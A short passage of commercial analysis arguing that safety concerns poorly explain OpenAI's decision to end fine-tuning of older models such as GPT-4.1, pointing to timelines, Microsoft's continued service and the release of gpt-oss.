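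Danger is an even weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision to close its older models to tuning. By the time OpenAI stops new training on GPT-4.1, that model will be almost 21 months old and far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. If its tuned versions were too dangerous, OpenAI would have had more reason to stop training at once than to let active customers continue for eight months, and Microsoft would hardly have extended its own service. Safety may still be part of the cost explanation, because running safety checks adds to the expense of a product with fewer users.

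OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is also evidence against danger as the reason for closing frontier models to tuning. The insurer can train gpt-oss on its own machines, where OpenAI neither screens the claims data nor tests the finished model.
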